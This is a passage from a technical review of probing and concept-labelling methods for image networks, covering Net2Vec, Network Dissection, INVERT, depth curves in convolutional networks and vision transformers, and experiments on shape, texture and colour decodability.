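M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

Here A_k(x) is the activation of channel k at that position for image x, and T_k is the same 0.5 per cent threshold as before. The term 1[...] equals 1 if A_k(x) exceeds T_k and 0 otherwise. Net2Vec learns the weights w_k separately for each concept, and the logistic function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Positions where M exceeds ½ belong to the predicted region. Since σ(0) = ½, these are the positions where the weights of the active channels add up to more than zero.

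Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a fur channel, 1.5 for a muzzle channel and −3 for a channel that responds to cats' faces. Where the fur and muzzle channels are active, the sum is 3.5 and M is 0.97, so the position counts as dog. Where the fur and cat-face channels are active, the sum is −1 and M is 0.27, so it does not. If one channel has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, the formula gives the outline of that channel, much as in Network Dissection.

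Background usually takes up far more of an image than the concept does, so Fong and Vedaldi give concept pixels more weight during training. For a concept that fills 1 per cent of the average image, each of its pixels counts 99 times as much as a background pixel. Their loss uses the predicted values M directly instead of their logarithms. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) point out in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* that this makes the problem non-convex, so training can stop at weights that are not the best available.

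For the simpler task of deciding whether an image contains the concept at all, Fong and Vedaldi use the pooled probe described earlier, without the 0.5 per cent threshold. For both tasks they compare all the channels together with a single channel, chosen using the training images and scored on new ones. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the single channel in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

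| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Detecting it in the image | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

A combination of all channels includes any individual channel as a special case, so with perfect training and unlimited data it could never do worse. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than its frequency. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* that the learned weights raised the IoU by up to 0.4 and classification accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. Even for colours, which a single channel might be expected to capture, combinations did up to four times as well as single channels.

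Some of the improvement in outlining probably comes from the threshold, which leaves a single conv5 channel active in only 0.5 per cent of positions. For an average image, that is less than one of the 169 positions in the channel's 13-by-13 map. One channel therefore can't cover a large dog, however well it responds to dogs, but a combination can join the small active regions of many channels. Classification has no such threshold, and learned weights still matched or beat the best channel for 85 to 90 per cent of concepts, so single channels do miss information that the rest of the layer contains.

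### Small and rare concepts

Fong and Vedaldi found that a lack of training examples was one of two main reasons why the learned weights did worse than one channel for some concepts. Of the 133 failures they counted in classification at conv5, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 training images, and all but one involved concepts with fewer than 100. A probe with 256 weights can easily overfit 20 images, while choosing one channel is much less prone to this.

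The other failures involved small objects and occurred only in the outlining task. Many concepts with poor results filled less than 1 per cent of an average image. On a 13-by-13 map, that is fewer than two positions, so a slight error in the outline changes the IoU greatly. Fong and Vedaldi add that the weighted loss becomes unstable for such objects. Because maps become coarser with depth, these problems would help to explain why learned weights have an advantage for 91.6 per cent of concepts at conv1 but only 75.7 per cent at conv5.

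These failures show little about how the network encodes the concepts. With more images or finer maps, a combination of channels might have outperformed the single channel for many of these concepts too.

### How many channels each category needs

To find out how many channels are useful, Fong and Vedaldi trained weights on all of them, kept the F channels with the largest absolute weights, and trained again using only those. They repeated this for different values of F.

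For outlining concepts at conv5, average performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. This test excluded scenes and textures, which have no pixel labels. For classification, scenes came close to their best accuracy with about 15 channels, while materials needed many more. Most categories levelled off by about 50.

Adding channels beyond the peak made performance worse for outlining materials and parts. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to the difficulty of the task, because parts are small and materials look least like the objects in ImageNet. With more weights to adjust, training was more likely to end at a poor solution.

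Concepts within a category varied a lot. For "airplane" and "sofa", outlines kept improving as Fong and Vedaldi added channels. For "bird" and "cow", they were best with a few channels and slightly worse with more. For "bottle" and "chair", performance was low throughout and declined after the first channel, probably because of overfitting and because their images came from more than one source.

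These numbers are best read as how many channels help a linear probe with the data available, not how many the network uses to store a concept. They would include channels that only cancel noise in others, and a shortage of training images can make the best number of channels too low. The numbers for outlining are also coarse, because Fong and Vedaldi tried only a few values, such as 8, 16 and 32.

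### Channels that serve several concepts

Many channels also respond to more than one concept. Fong and Vedaldi list 13 conv5 channels that reached an IoU above 0.15 for at least two concepts, on both the training and the validation images. Unit 66 scored 0.21 for "horse", 0.21 for "sheep" and 0.20 for "cow". It seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals, for which Broden has no label. Unit 248 matched "bicycle", "steering wheel", "swirly" and "labyrinth", apparently because it responds to circular and swirling patterns. Such a channel may consistently detect a single feature that is missing from the list of concepts.

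In the early layers, some channels have to be the best match for several concepts. AlexNet's conv1 has 64 channels in Fong and Vedaldi's version, so if the 682 concepts with pixel labels were spread evenly, each channel would be the best match for almost 11. The actual spread was uneven, and about 15 per cent of conv1 channels were the best match for at least 20 concepts each. One of these was the best channel for "red", with an IoU of 0.10, but also for "taillight" (0.05), "motorbike" (0.02) and "person" (0.02), so a concept's best match in the layer can still overlap with it very little.

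A channel is polysemantic if it responds to several concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes one earlier approach to separating these concepts, which groups a channel's responses by circuit, the connected parts of the network that produced each response. The grouping identifies which concept the channel is responding to in a given image, but it does not separate the concepts in the network itself.

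### How the two findings fit together

In Network Dissection's rotation test, Bau and colleagues found that channels match concepts better than random directions do. In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi found that channels match most concepts less well than directions trained to match them. These results are compatible if training aligns concepts with channels only partly. The channel closest to "dog" would then carry much of the information about dogs, and other channels would carry the rest.

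Net2Vec's weights support this interpretation. Fong and Vedaldi checked whether the channels that outline a concept well on their own also receive large positive weights in the combination, and found a significant correlation for 47 per cent of concepts at conv1 and 82 per cent at conv5. In the later layers, therefore, the learned combination usually relies on the channels that Network Dissection would pick out, and adds others.

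The gap between one channel and a combination is most obvious in ordinary images. For many images of dogs or trains, the best single channel had an IoU of exactly zero, often because it never reached its threshold. Researchers often illustrate a channel with the images that activate it most. These can look very convincing, so Fong and Vedaldi instead chose examples at every tenth percentile of the non-zero scores. For dogs and aeroplanes, the outlines from learned weights were recognisable in most of these examples, while those from single channels made sense only near the top of the range. Even the strongest responses can mislead, since the conv5 channel that best outlined trains responded more strongly to 26 images without a train than to any image with one.

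The weights also allow concepts to be compared. In the outlining task, the concepts closest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse", which look similar. In the classification task, they were "muzzle" and "paw", which appear in the same images as dogs. A probe that only has to decide whether a dog is somewhere in the image can use anything that tends to appear with one, but a probe that outlines the dog has to separate it from its surroundings. The same concept can therefore have quite different vectors in the two tasks.

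Later work often treats single channels and combinations alike. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a "unit" as any function that turns the network's input into a single number, such as a neuron, a channel or a weighted sum of neurons. IoU can score any of these that produces a map. Doumanoglou and colleagues, in their 2025 work on encoding directions, still used Network Dissection's IoU to name their learned directions, and counted 407 interpretable detectors.

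### Scoring channels without masks

Network Dissection needs pixel labels, which take a lot of work to make. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, by Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, proposed INVERT, which needs only one label per image. INVERT averages a channel's map to a single number and measures how well this number separates images with the concept from images without it. The score is the AUC, which is the fraction of pairs of one image with the concept and one without it in which the image with the concept has the higher activation. If two images with the concept have activations of 5 and 3, and two without it have 4 and 1, the image with the concept is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

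Because the AUC is equivalent to a standard statistic, the Mann–Whitney U, researchers can calculate how likely a score is to arise by chance. Bykov and colleagues see this as an advantage over IoU, whose values are often so small that they could be coincidences. But the usual significance test applies to one channel and one concept. When researchers choose the best of more than a thousand labels, some labels will pass the test by chance unless the researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

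INVERT can also combine labels using AND, OR and NOT, so a channel that responds to both cats and foxes could be named "cat OR fox". There are too many combinations to try all of them, so the search extends only the most promising ones at each step.

The highest scores tended to go to single, narrow classes. Each class has 50 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so even with an AUC of 0.99, about 500 images of other things have a higher activation than an average image of the class. Bykov and colleagues therefore allow a minimum concept size, such as 1 per cent of all images. This minimum gives broader names but lowers the AUC, and longer combinations of labels recover some of the loss.

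Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output neurons, whose meanings are known because each stands for one class. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named between 73 and 87 per cent of them correctly, and Network Dissection about 19 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair to Network Dissection, because these neurons output a single number instead of a map, and the masks were only rough boxes around the objects. In two networks that output maps, the methods were much closer, at 98.8 against 95.1 per cent in one and 95.2 per cent each in the other.

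Like Network Dissection, INVERT can assign only the labels it is given. It labelled one neuron in a ResNet-18 "African chameleon". After Bykov and colleagues added 100 images with text watermarks, half in Chinese and half in Latin script, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

Bykov and colleagues also combined neurons by logic instead of weighted sums. To detect boathouses with a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, they took the neurons that best matched "boat", "house" and "lakeside". They rescaled each neuron's output to between 0 and 1 and used the smallest of the three, which is high only if all three are high. This detected boathouses better than any of the neurons alone, and combining them required no training.

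### Concepts at several levels

Broden's labels don't record any relation between "horse", "sheep" and "cow", so a channel that responds to all three has to be labelled with just one of them. Massidda and Bacciu address this in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* by using WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a cat is a feline and a feline is an animal. They create a mask for each broader concept by joining the masks of everything that belongs to it. This turned Broden's 672 object labels into 1,177 concepts without any new labelling.

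Suppose that horses, sheep and cows each cover 30 cells in a set of images, and that a channel is active in 10 cells of each animal and nowhere else. Its IoU with "horse" is 10/(30 + 30 − 10) = 0.2, and its IoU with "sheep" or "cow" is the same. A broader concept that includes all three animals covers 90 cells, and the channel is active in 30 of them, so its IoU with that concept is 30/90 = 0.33. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that Massidda and Bacciu matched to single channels by IoU were broader concepts of this kind.

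They also propose a different score for polysemantic channels. Recall is the share of a concept's area in which the channel is active, so in the example with 20 active and 30 labelled cells it is 10/30, or 0.33. Unlike IoU, recall doesn't fall when a channel also responds to other things. For one ResNet-18 channel that responds to buildings, IoU ranked "house" first, with 0.10, while recall ranked "bandstand" first, with 0.63, followed by "pavilion" and "shed". Recall identifies more of the concepts that activate a channel, but it favours rare ones, because a channel active in 0.5 per cent of the image area could cover every bandstand in the collection but only a small part of the sky.

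Massidda and Bacciu apply the same procedure to combinations of neurons. For each concept and layer, they learn a weight vector that predicts the concept's mask from the activations, then test it on new images. The broader concepts again increased the number of good matches considerably. The main difference from Net2Vec is that they use the activations themselves, without first reducing each channel to active or inactive.

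### A separate vector for each image

All these methods look for one channel or one vector per concept. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that this hides differences within a concept. A network may respond to nearby cars in one way and to distant cars in another, and a vector trained on both would be a compromise. They say that 50 to 100 training images are enough to average out the smaller groups.

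Their alternative is to fit a vector to every image. For an image x with concept mask c, they look for

v = argmin L(P(v; x), c)

where P(v; x) is the weighted sum of the layer's maps, enlarged to the size of the mask, and L is nearly the same loss as in Net2Vec. Net2Vec would add up this loss over all images and find a single v. With one vector per image, researchers can instead group similar vectors together and see what the images in each group have in common.

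For "car", the groups corresponded to nearby, middle-distance and distant cars in several networks. Mikriukov and colleagues also found that different concepts can overlap. In DETR, a network that locates objects in images, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks were partly mixed. Some of this overlap comes from the labels, because a vehicle labelled as both a car and a truck produces two nearly identical vectors.

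Each vector also depends on the background. In a picture of a cat on a sofa, the vector has to separate the cat from the sofa, and if there is a dog beside the cat, it has to separate the cat from the dog too. The vectors for two cats can therefore differ because their backgrounds differ, even if the network responds to both cats in the same way. Mikriukov and colleagues use this dependence on the background to search for images with a similar object in a similar setting.

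In tests on 950 photographs, the average IoU was between 0.63 and 0.69 in seven layers of MobileNetV3, a small image classifier. These scores are much higher than typical single channels get, but each vector was scored on the same image it was fitted to. Mikriukov and colleagues don't expect a vector from one image to work well on others. To outline a concept in new images, they average the vectors within a group or over all the images.

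## At what depth concepts become readable

In networks trained on ImageNet, probes for the network's own classes improve at almost every step from input to output. Colours are an exception to the general improvement with depth, some patterns are easiest to read in the middle of the network, and shape becomes harder to read in the last few layers. These results also depend on the probing method, because layers differ in size and resolution, and a probe that works well on one layer may work poorly on another.

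### The network's own classes

Alain and Bengio attached a probe to the output of each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks and trained it to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The blocks form four stages, each with twice as many channels as the one before. The table gives the share of validation images that the probes misclassified:

| Stage | Blocks | Channels | Error after first block | Error after last block |
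|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

At the input, the probe's error was 0.99, compared with 0.999 for guessing. It then fell after every block except one, where it rose from 0.76 to 0.77. Alain and Bengio averaged each map to a single number, so the probes in the last stage had eight times as many inputs as those in the first. The extra inputs cannot account for most of the improvement, because 0.53 of the 0.63 drop in error between the first block and the last came within stages, where the number of channels stays the same.

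Training directly encourages linear readability only at the end of the network. The loss depends on the final output, and the last layer is a linear classifier, so training pushes the last block towards activations from which a weighted sum can pick out the class. Training also adjusts the fifth block, but only to help the eleven blocks after it produce a better answer. The fifth block could in principle encode the class in a form that no linear probe can read, as long as the later blocks could decode it.

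Alain and Bengio call linear separability in the middle layers a by-product, and they found its regularity surprising. They suggest that the representations are somewhat "greedy", meaning that each layer gets as close to the answer as it can. ResNet-50's shortcuts might encourage this, since they let each block improve a partial answer without rebuilding it. But shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because Alain and Bengio saw nearly the same steady improvement in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with only two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones (layers in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs).

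Some of the improvement in the digit network needed no training. With random weights, the probe error still fell from 8 to 2 per cent, mostly at the first ReLU. Digits are far easier to classify than ImageNet's classes, but the result means that a rise in probe accuracy over the first few layers is not by itself evidence that the network has learned anything.

### Colours and clothing

When Fong and Vedaldi averaged their Net2Vec results by category at each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, both tasks generally became easier with depth, except for colours. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the pixels already contain colour in a form that a weighted sum can use, and the first layer's filters span all three colour values. Later layers can add little, and training a network to recognise cars of any colour may lead it to discard colour information.

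An earlier study, *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations* (Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues, 2016), found a similar order without training probes. It used 173,175 clothing listings from the online market Etsy and the 250 most frequent adjectives in their descriptions. For each adjective, it compared the distributions of each channel's activations over listings with and without the word, then selected the channel in each layer whose two distributions differed most.

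In the first layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, the words that stood out most included "orange", "colorful" and "vibrant". In the fourth they included "vintage" and "romantic", and in the last hidden layer "sleeve" and "acrylic". Vittayakorn and colleagues divided each word's score in a layer by its total over all layers, so the lists show where a word stands out relative to other layers, not how accurately a probe would detect it. The sellers' wording also affected the lists. For example, "genuine" ranked high in a late layer, probably because it usually appeared in "genuine leather".

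### Snakes and changes in detail

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, traced two concepts through a ResNet-18. They trained the network on a tenth of ImageNet, and it reached about 45 per cent accuracy. One concept, "snakes", combined 17 ImageNet classes. The other was a high-low frequency pattern, in which a finely detailed region borders a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background.

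Probes for snakes became more accurate with depth throughout the network. Probes for the high-low pattern were most accurate in the middle, and their accuracy fell after the third of the network's four stages. Konz and colleagues attribute the difference to the training labels, which required the network to distinguish snakes from other things. The high-low pattern was useful only as a component of other concepts, and the researchers suggest that the later layers merge it into those concepts.

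The evidence for the high-low curve is weaker than for the snake curve. Konz and colleagues tested the snake probes on 170 images but the high-low probes on only 20, so each image changed the accuracy by 5 percentage points. They also chose as high-low examples the images that most strongly activated certain neurons in a middle layer of another network, InceptionV1. A concept defined this way could well be easiest to read from middle layers.

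Konz and colleagues used TRAK to estimate how much each training image contributed to a probe's predictions. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights, attached a probe to each, and combined the estimates. The most influential images for snake probes in an early layer had textures common in snakes, while those for probes in deeper layers showed whole snakes. Two probes with the same label can therefore depend on different visual evidence, and a curve that rises smoothly with depth may combine results from a detector of scaly textures and a detector of snakes.

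Konz and colleagues then removed the 10,000 most influential images, about 8 per cent of the training set, and retrained the networks. The accuracy of the probes in the third stage did not change for either concept. They conclude that the network learns a concept from many examples rather than a few crucial ones. However, the test for the high-low pattern used 20 images, so it could easily miss a small decline.

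### Shape and texture

Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. They are more likely to label a picture of a knife with an elephant's skin "elephant" than "knife". *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether such networks still carry information about shape. It used 1,200 images that combine 16 shapes with 16 textures, and trained linear probes to predict either the shape or the texture, with a chance accuracy of 6.25 per cent.

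At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified the shape in 77.9 per cent of images and the texture in 65.6 per cent. After ResNet-50's last block, texture scored higher, at 80.9 per cent against 66.2 per cent for shape. AlexNet's own classifications matched the shape in only 19.3 per cent of images, and ResNet-50's in 15.7 per cent. These figures are not strictly comparable with the probe scores, because only the probes were trained on images of this kind. Still, much more information about shape was available in these layers than the networks' outputs reflected.

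In AlexNet, shape was easier to read than texture in all the convolutional layers, though texture became more readable with depth. In the fully connected layers at the end, shape became less readable while texture continued to become more so. In ResNet-50, shape became less readable at the step that averages each 7-by-7 map to one number. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the networks' classification layers remove information about shape.

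ResNet-50's averaging step discards positions, and a shape depends on how its parts are arranged, whereas a texture looks much the same wherever it appears. The step has no weights, so it cannot have learned to remove anything. A probe placed after it also receives only 1/49 as many numbers as one placed before it. For the Broden objects that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied, the same reduction slightly improved test accuracy, so averaging can make some concepts easier to decode and others harder.

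All these scores are slightly optimistic because Hermann and colleagues reported each probe's highest accuracy on the held-out images during training. The texture labels are also difficult for people, who named the textures correctly only 14.2 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment with these images. The images were made with a method that uses the features of an ImageNet-trained network to paint one picture in the style of another, which may make their textures unusually easy for similar networks.

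### Comparing layers with word vectors

Another way to follow meaning through a network is to compare its activations with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers derived from text, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. In *Words as a window*, Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021) checked whether classes with similar word vectors also have similar activations. This comparison uses only correlations, so it doesn't require a probe.

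For one image of each class, they correlated a layer's activations with those for every other class. These correlations give each class a profile, which might show that "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "bus". They made the same kind of profile from the word vectors. They then took two classes at a time and tested whether the image profiles matched their own word profiles better than each other's. If the image profiles for "cat" and "bus" correlate with their own word profiles at 0.4 and 0.3, and with each other's at 0.1 and 0.2, the correct pairing adds up to 0.7 and the swapped one to 0.3, so the pair passes. By chance, half of all pairs would pass.

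In ResNet-50 and another classifier, Inception-v3, the pass rate rose from the early layers to the late ones, but with peaks and troughs. In ResNet-50, it was always higher just before or after a block than inside one. This is probably because the layers inside a block compute only the correction that the block will add to its input, so their activations lack most of what the network has already computed. Alain and Bengio placed their ResNet-50 probes only after the additions, which helps to explain why their curve looks smooth.

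Dharmaretnam and colleagues also followed a third network, FractalNet, as it trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The early layers reached their final pass rates within the first few passes through the data, while the later layers improved for much longer. When the researchers shuffled the labels and trained the network until it had memorised 99.9 per cent of them, the pass rate stayed low. The match with word vectors therefore depends on the network learning real categories, not just fitting the training set.

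The same comparison helps test whether the right class can be recovered from a network's middle layers when its output is wrong. Dharmaretnam and colleagues slightly altered 100 photographs so that a network would give a chosen wrong answer, using six wrong classes for each photograph. Of the 600 resulting adversarial images, 596 fooled Inception-v3. At each layer, the researchers tested whether the activations were closer to the word for the true class or the word for the wrong one.

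On average, the early layers favoured the true class and the late layers favoured the wrong one. When the two classes were very different in meaning, the true class stayed ahead until quite late in the network. When the wrong class was the most similar one available, the test stayed near chance through most layers. So the middle layers retain some evidence for the right answer, but the test compared only two known candidates. Someone who saw only the wrong output would have to pick the true class out of hundreds.

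There is less evidence about ordinary mistakes. Dharmaretnam and colleagues picked a few examples by hand, including a wheelbarrow that a network labelled "shovel". The picture also contained a shovel, and "wheelbarrow" was among the network's five most likely answers. They take this as a sign that the activations carried both meanings. However, this evidence comes from the network's output, and they did not test whether the middle layers favoured the right class.

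### What distorts a depth curve

A depth curve compares scores from layers that differ in both their representations and the probes used to read them. Inception-v3's first few layers output millions of numbers per image, so a single probe for all the ImageNet classes would take up several gigabytes, more than the network itself. Alain and Bengio therefore gave the probes a fixed random subset of the activations. For ResNet-50, they averaged each feature map instead. A random subset keeps some information about position but ignores most of the layer, while averaging uses the whole layer but discards position, so the two networks' curves are not directly comparable.

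Averaging also affects early layers more than late ones. In ResNet-50's first stage, each map has 56 by 56 positions, so averaging merges 3,136 values into one. In the last stage, it merges only 49. A probe on averaged early activations can measure how much of an edge or colour an image contains, but not where it is. A late channel may already respond to a particular arrangement of edges, and averaging preserves that response. Averaging the input leaves only the mean red, green and blue, so an error of 0.99 there doesn't show how much a linear probe could learn from the individual pixels.

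Keeping every position does not solve the problem, because a probe on the first stage would then have eight times as many weights as one on the last and would be more likely to overfit. Both choices can therefore make early layers look worse and the curve steeper. As a partial check, Konz and colleagues gave every probe the same small number of nonzero weights. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of the layers stayed similar, which suggests that layer size was not the main reason for their results.

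The coarser maps of late layers make it harder for a probe to outline a concept. For example, a 224-pixel image might contain an object of 16 by 16 pixels. A 56-by-56 map divides the image into cells of 4 by 4 pixels, so 16 cells can cover the object exactly. On a 7-by-7 map, each cell is 32 by 32 pixels. Even if only the right cell is active, the IoU is 256/1,024, or 0.25. Interpolation can soften the cell's edges, but it cannot restore the object's exact position. For small objects, an outlining score can therefore fall with depth even while the layers become better at detecting them.

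The number of possible labels affects both a probe's accuracy and how much that accuracy can rise with depth. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained one set of probes to choose among 10 typical colours and another among 708 kinds of object. Always choosing the most common colour gives 14 per cent accuracy, while guessing the object gives about 0.14 per cent, so 40 per cent accuracy is a much better result for objects than for colours. Chen and colleagues therefore compare only how accuracy on each task changes with depth. Easy tasks can also hide improvement in later layers, because a probe that scores 99 per cent in an early layer can barely improve.

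### Vision transformers and other recent networks

Most layer-by-layer results from 2025 and 2026 concern vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. In each of its blocks, an attention step mixes information between the patches, and then a small feedforward network processes each token separately. Many of these models learn without class labels and serve as general-purpose encoders, so their last layer is not necessarily trained to predict the labels that a researcher wants to read.

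The older pattern holds only in part. The last layer is still the most common place to find the best probe, but an earlier layer often does better when the images or labels differ from those in training. The largest comparison comes from Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, who trained almost 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 image collections. They tested eight points inside every block as well as different blocks. The table shows the probe accuracy at the output of the last block and, in brackets, how many percentage points the best position anywhere in the model added:

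| Images | ViT | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | AIMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 94.9 (+1.2) | 99.0 (+0.1) | 98.8 (+0.1) | 98.1 (+0.3) |
| Textures (DTD) | 72.6 (+2.6) | 81.6 (+1.2) | 82.7 (+1.5) | 83.9 (+0.6) |
| Quick drawings (Quickdraw) | 43.5 (+4.1) | 59.6 (+8.4) | 61.0 (+7.0) | 60.7 (+6.9) |

ViT learned from class labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone, and AIMv2 by predicting the next part of its input. In these models, textures from the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) are nearly as readable in the last layer as in any other. For the drawings, which look least like photographs, concepts are clearly more readable in layers before the last.

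Odonnat and colleagues got a similar result by changing the images gradually. They trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on versions with blur, noise and other corruptions. The best layer came earlier as the corruption got worse. This may help reconcile studies from 2025 that seemed to conflict. As Odonnat and colleagues summarise them, Skean and colleagues found that the last layer worked best in ViT and DINOv2, while Uselis and Oh found that middle layers worked better in ViT, particularly when the test images differed from those used for training.

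In another experiment, they probed a model before and after further training on the images of interest. Before this training, when the images differed a lot from the original training data, probe accuracy rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Afterwards, it rose steadily to the last layer. Alain and Bengio's smooth curve therefore seems typical of a network probed for the task it was trained on, not a general property of depth.

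The position inside a block often mattered more than the choice of block. The best probe used activations from the middle of the feedforward network in 65 per cent of the combinations of model and image collection, and the block's output, where researchers usually look, in only 6 per cent. The inner activations generally contain more numbers per token, which may explain some of their advantage. Odonnat and colleagues picked the best of many positions by test accuracy, so the gains in the table are slightly larger than they would be on fresh images.

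*From Colors to Classes* (2025) matched individual neurons in vision transformers to concepts and found mostly colours and textures in early layers and objects in late ones, much as in convolutional networks. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) measured how closely the arrangement of colours in each layer of eleven encoders matches a human-like arrangement. The match weakened towards the output in all but two, both masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches of an image and so have to preserve its colours through to the last layer.

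Typical colours follow a different pattern across layers. Chen and colleagues probed for them in greyscale images, and in most of the five encoders they tested, accuracy rose from the early to the middle layers. In some it then declined, even though probes for the object's identity kept improving. The decline was clearest in ViT-MAE, a masked autoencoder. Reconstructing a greyscale image does not require knowing the usual colour of a banana, so such a model could plausibly preserve visible colour through its last layers while typical colour becomes harder to read.

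For textures, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compared convolutional networks with transformers, using one early, one middle and one deep layer from each model. Probes worked best on the deep layer in every model except iGPT, where they worked best on the middle layer. The paper attributes the exception to iGPT being an autoencoder, a model that learns to reproduce its input. With only three layers per model, the comparison could easily miss a peak between the middle and the end.

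Probe accuracy can peak earlier for tasks that depend on the layout of a scene. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether probes can tell an object from its background. On photographs, accuracy rose over the first few layers and peaked around the middle in most models. The early-layer probes did better than chance on photographs but fell to about chance on synthetic images designed to test whether they had learned the general rule. They had apparently relied on cues that accompany objects in photographs, so their accuracy on photographs overstated how early the models separate objects from backgrounds.

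## Why some concepts are decodable and others are not

A concept can be easy to decode because the network's task requires it, because it is simple to compute from the pixels, or because it correlates with something else the network has learned. Researchers can rarely tell these explanations apart using photographs. Hermann and Lampinen therefore made images whose properties they could set separately, and compared what probes could decode from networks before and after training.

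Research has found that how well a probe can read a feature from a trained network depends mostly on how easily it can read that feature from the untrained network and whether the training task needs it. Studies of faces and everyday scenes mostly support this. The main exception is the position and size of objects, which can become easier to read in deeper layers even when the task doesn't require them.

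### Images with independent shape, texture and colour

The main collection, called Trifeature, combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Hermann and Lampinen drew 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, placing and rotating the shape at random. Because every combination appears equally often, an image's colour gives no information about its shape or texture. In a second collection, each image shows a large letter (the shape) made of small copies of another letter (the texture), such as an H made of small Ts.

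AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained from random weights to classify Trifeature images by one feature, the target. Training used only seven of the ten values of each property. A network trained to classify colour was then tested on new shapes or textures, so it could not succeed by memorising combinations.

The probes were linear, with one weighted sum for each possible value. Guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time on Trifeature and 4.3 per cent on the letters. Hermann and Lampinen tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for each probe and reported the best validation accuracy, so the scores are slightly optimistic. They probed only late layers: AlexNet's last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, and ResNet-50 just before and after its final averaging step.

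### What a network with random weights preserves

Probes could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50 before either network was trained. In both networks, accuracy was next highest for shape, then texture, and both were well above chance. On the letters, probes read both shape and texture with over 60 per cent accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and about 25 per cent from ResNet-50 before averaging.

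Random weights can preserve this much because each filter still computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and two different colours almost always produce different sums. An object's colour affects every position the object covers, so a probe can pick up the difference almost anywhere. Shape depends on the arrangement of edges, which changes whenever the object moves or turns. This reasoning doesn't explain why texture came last, though, since a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to identify any of the Trifeature textures.

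Accuracy fell in AlexNet's fully connected layers, but their small size may explain this as much as their random weights do. For Trifeature, Hermann and Lampinen had reduced each of these layers to 29 outputs, whereas the last convolutional layer has 9,216. They leave the effect of layer size as an open question.

### What training strengthens and weakens

Hermann and Lampinen found that training made the target feature easier to decode wherever its score was not already perfect, which they call enhancement. The other features became harder to decode but stayed above chance, which they call partial suppression. In AlexNet, the suppressed features were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode with each fully connected layer.

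The last layers of a network that names colours must produce the same answer for a red square and a red triangle. Training may suppress information about shape by moving the activations for these two images closer together, which would leave smaller differences for a shape probe to detect. Some of this information can remain because training does not penalise it directly.

According to one theory, deep networks discard information their task doesn't need, but researchers have decoded plenty of such information from trained networks. Partial suppression is compatible with both the theory and these findings, because a feature can become much harder to decode while accuracy stays above chance.

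Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, found a similar change without using a probe. They trained a small classifier, SqueezeNet, to recognise handwritten digits with random foreground and background colours, and examined its last convolutional layer at 20 points during training. For each point, they trained a reversible network to generate many images that all produce the same activations in that layer. The layer has kept whatever information stays the same across these images and lost whatever varies.

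Early in training, the activations depended strongly on both colours. Later they depended mostly on the digit, and this dependence rose with the classifier's accuracy. The network, images and method all differ from Hermann and Lampinen's, so suppression is less likely to be an artefact of their probes.

### Two features that predict the same label

In photographs, useful features often occur together. To imitate this, Hermann and Lampinen matched pairs of features in the training images, for example by making every triangle red and every trapezoid orange. The network could then learn the label from either feature. They trained the probes on images without this match, so a shape probe could not score well by detecting colour.

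One feature always became much more readable than the other. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was more readable than shape, and shape was more readable than texture, which is the same order as in the untrained networks. The less readable feature sometimes became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, this happened to shape when it was paired with colour, and to texture when it was paired with shape.

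Training may do little to improve a network's representation of shape because it adjusts weights only while the network makes errors. Colour is decodable from the start, so the network can quickly learn to use it. Once its errors are small, the weights change little, even if shape is still poorly represented.

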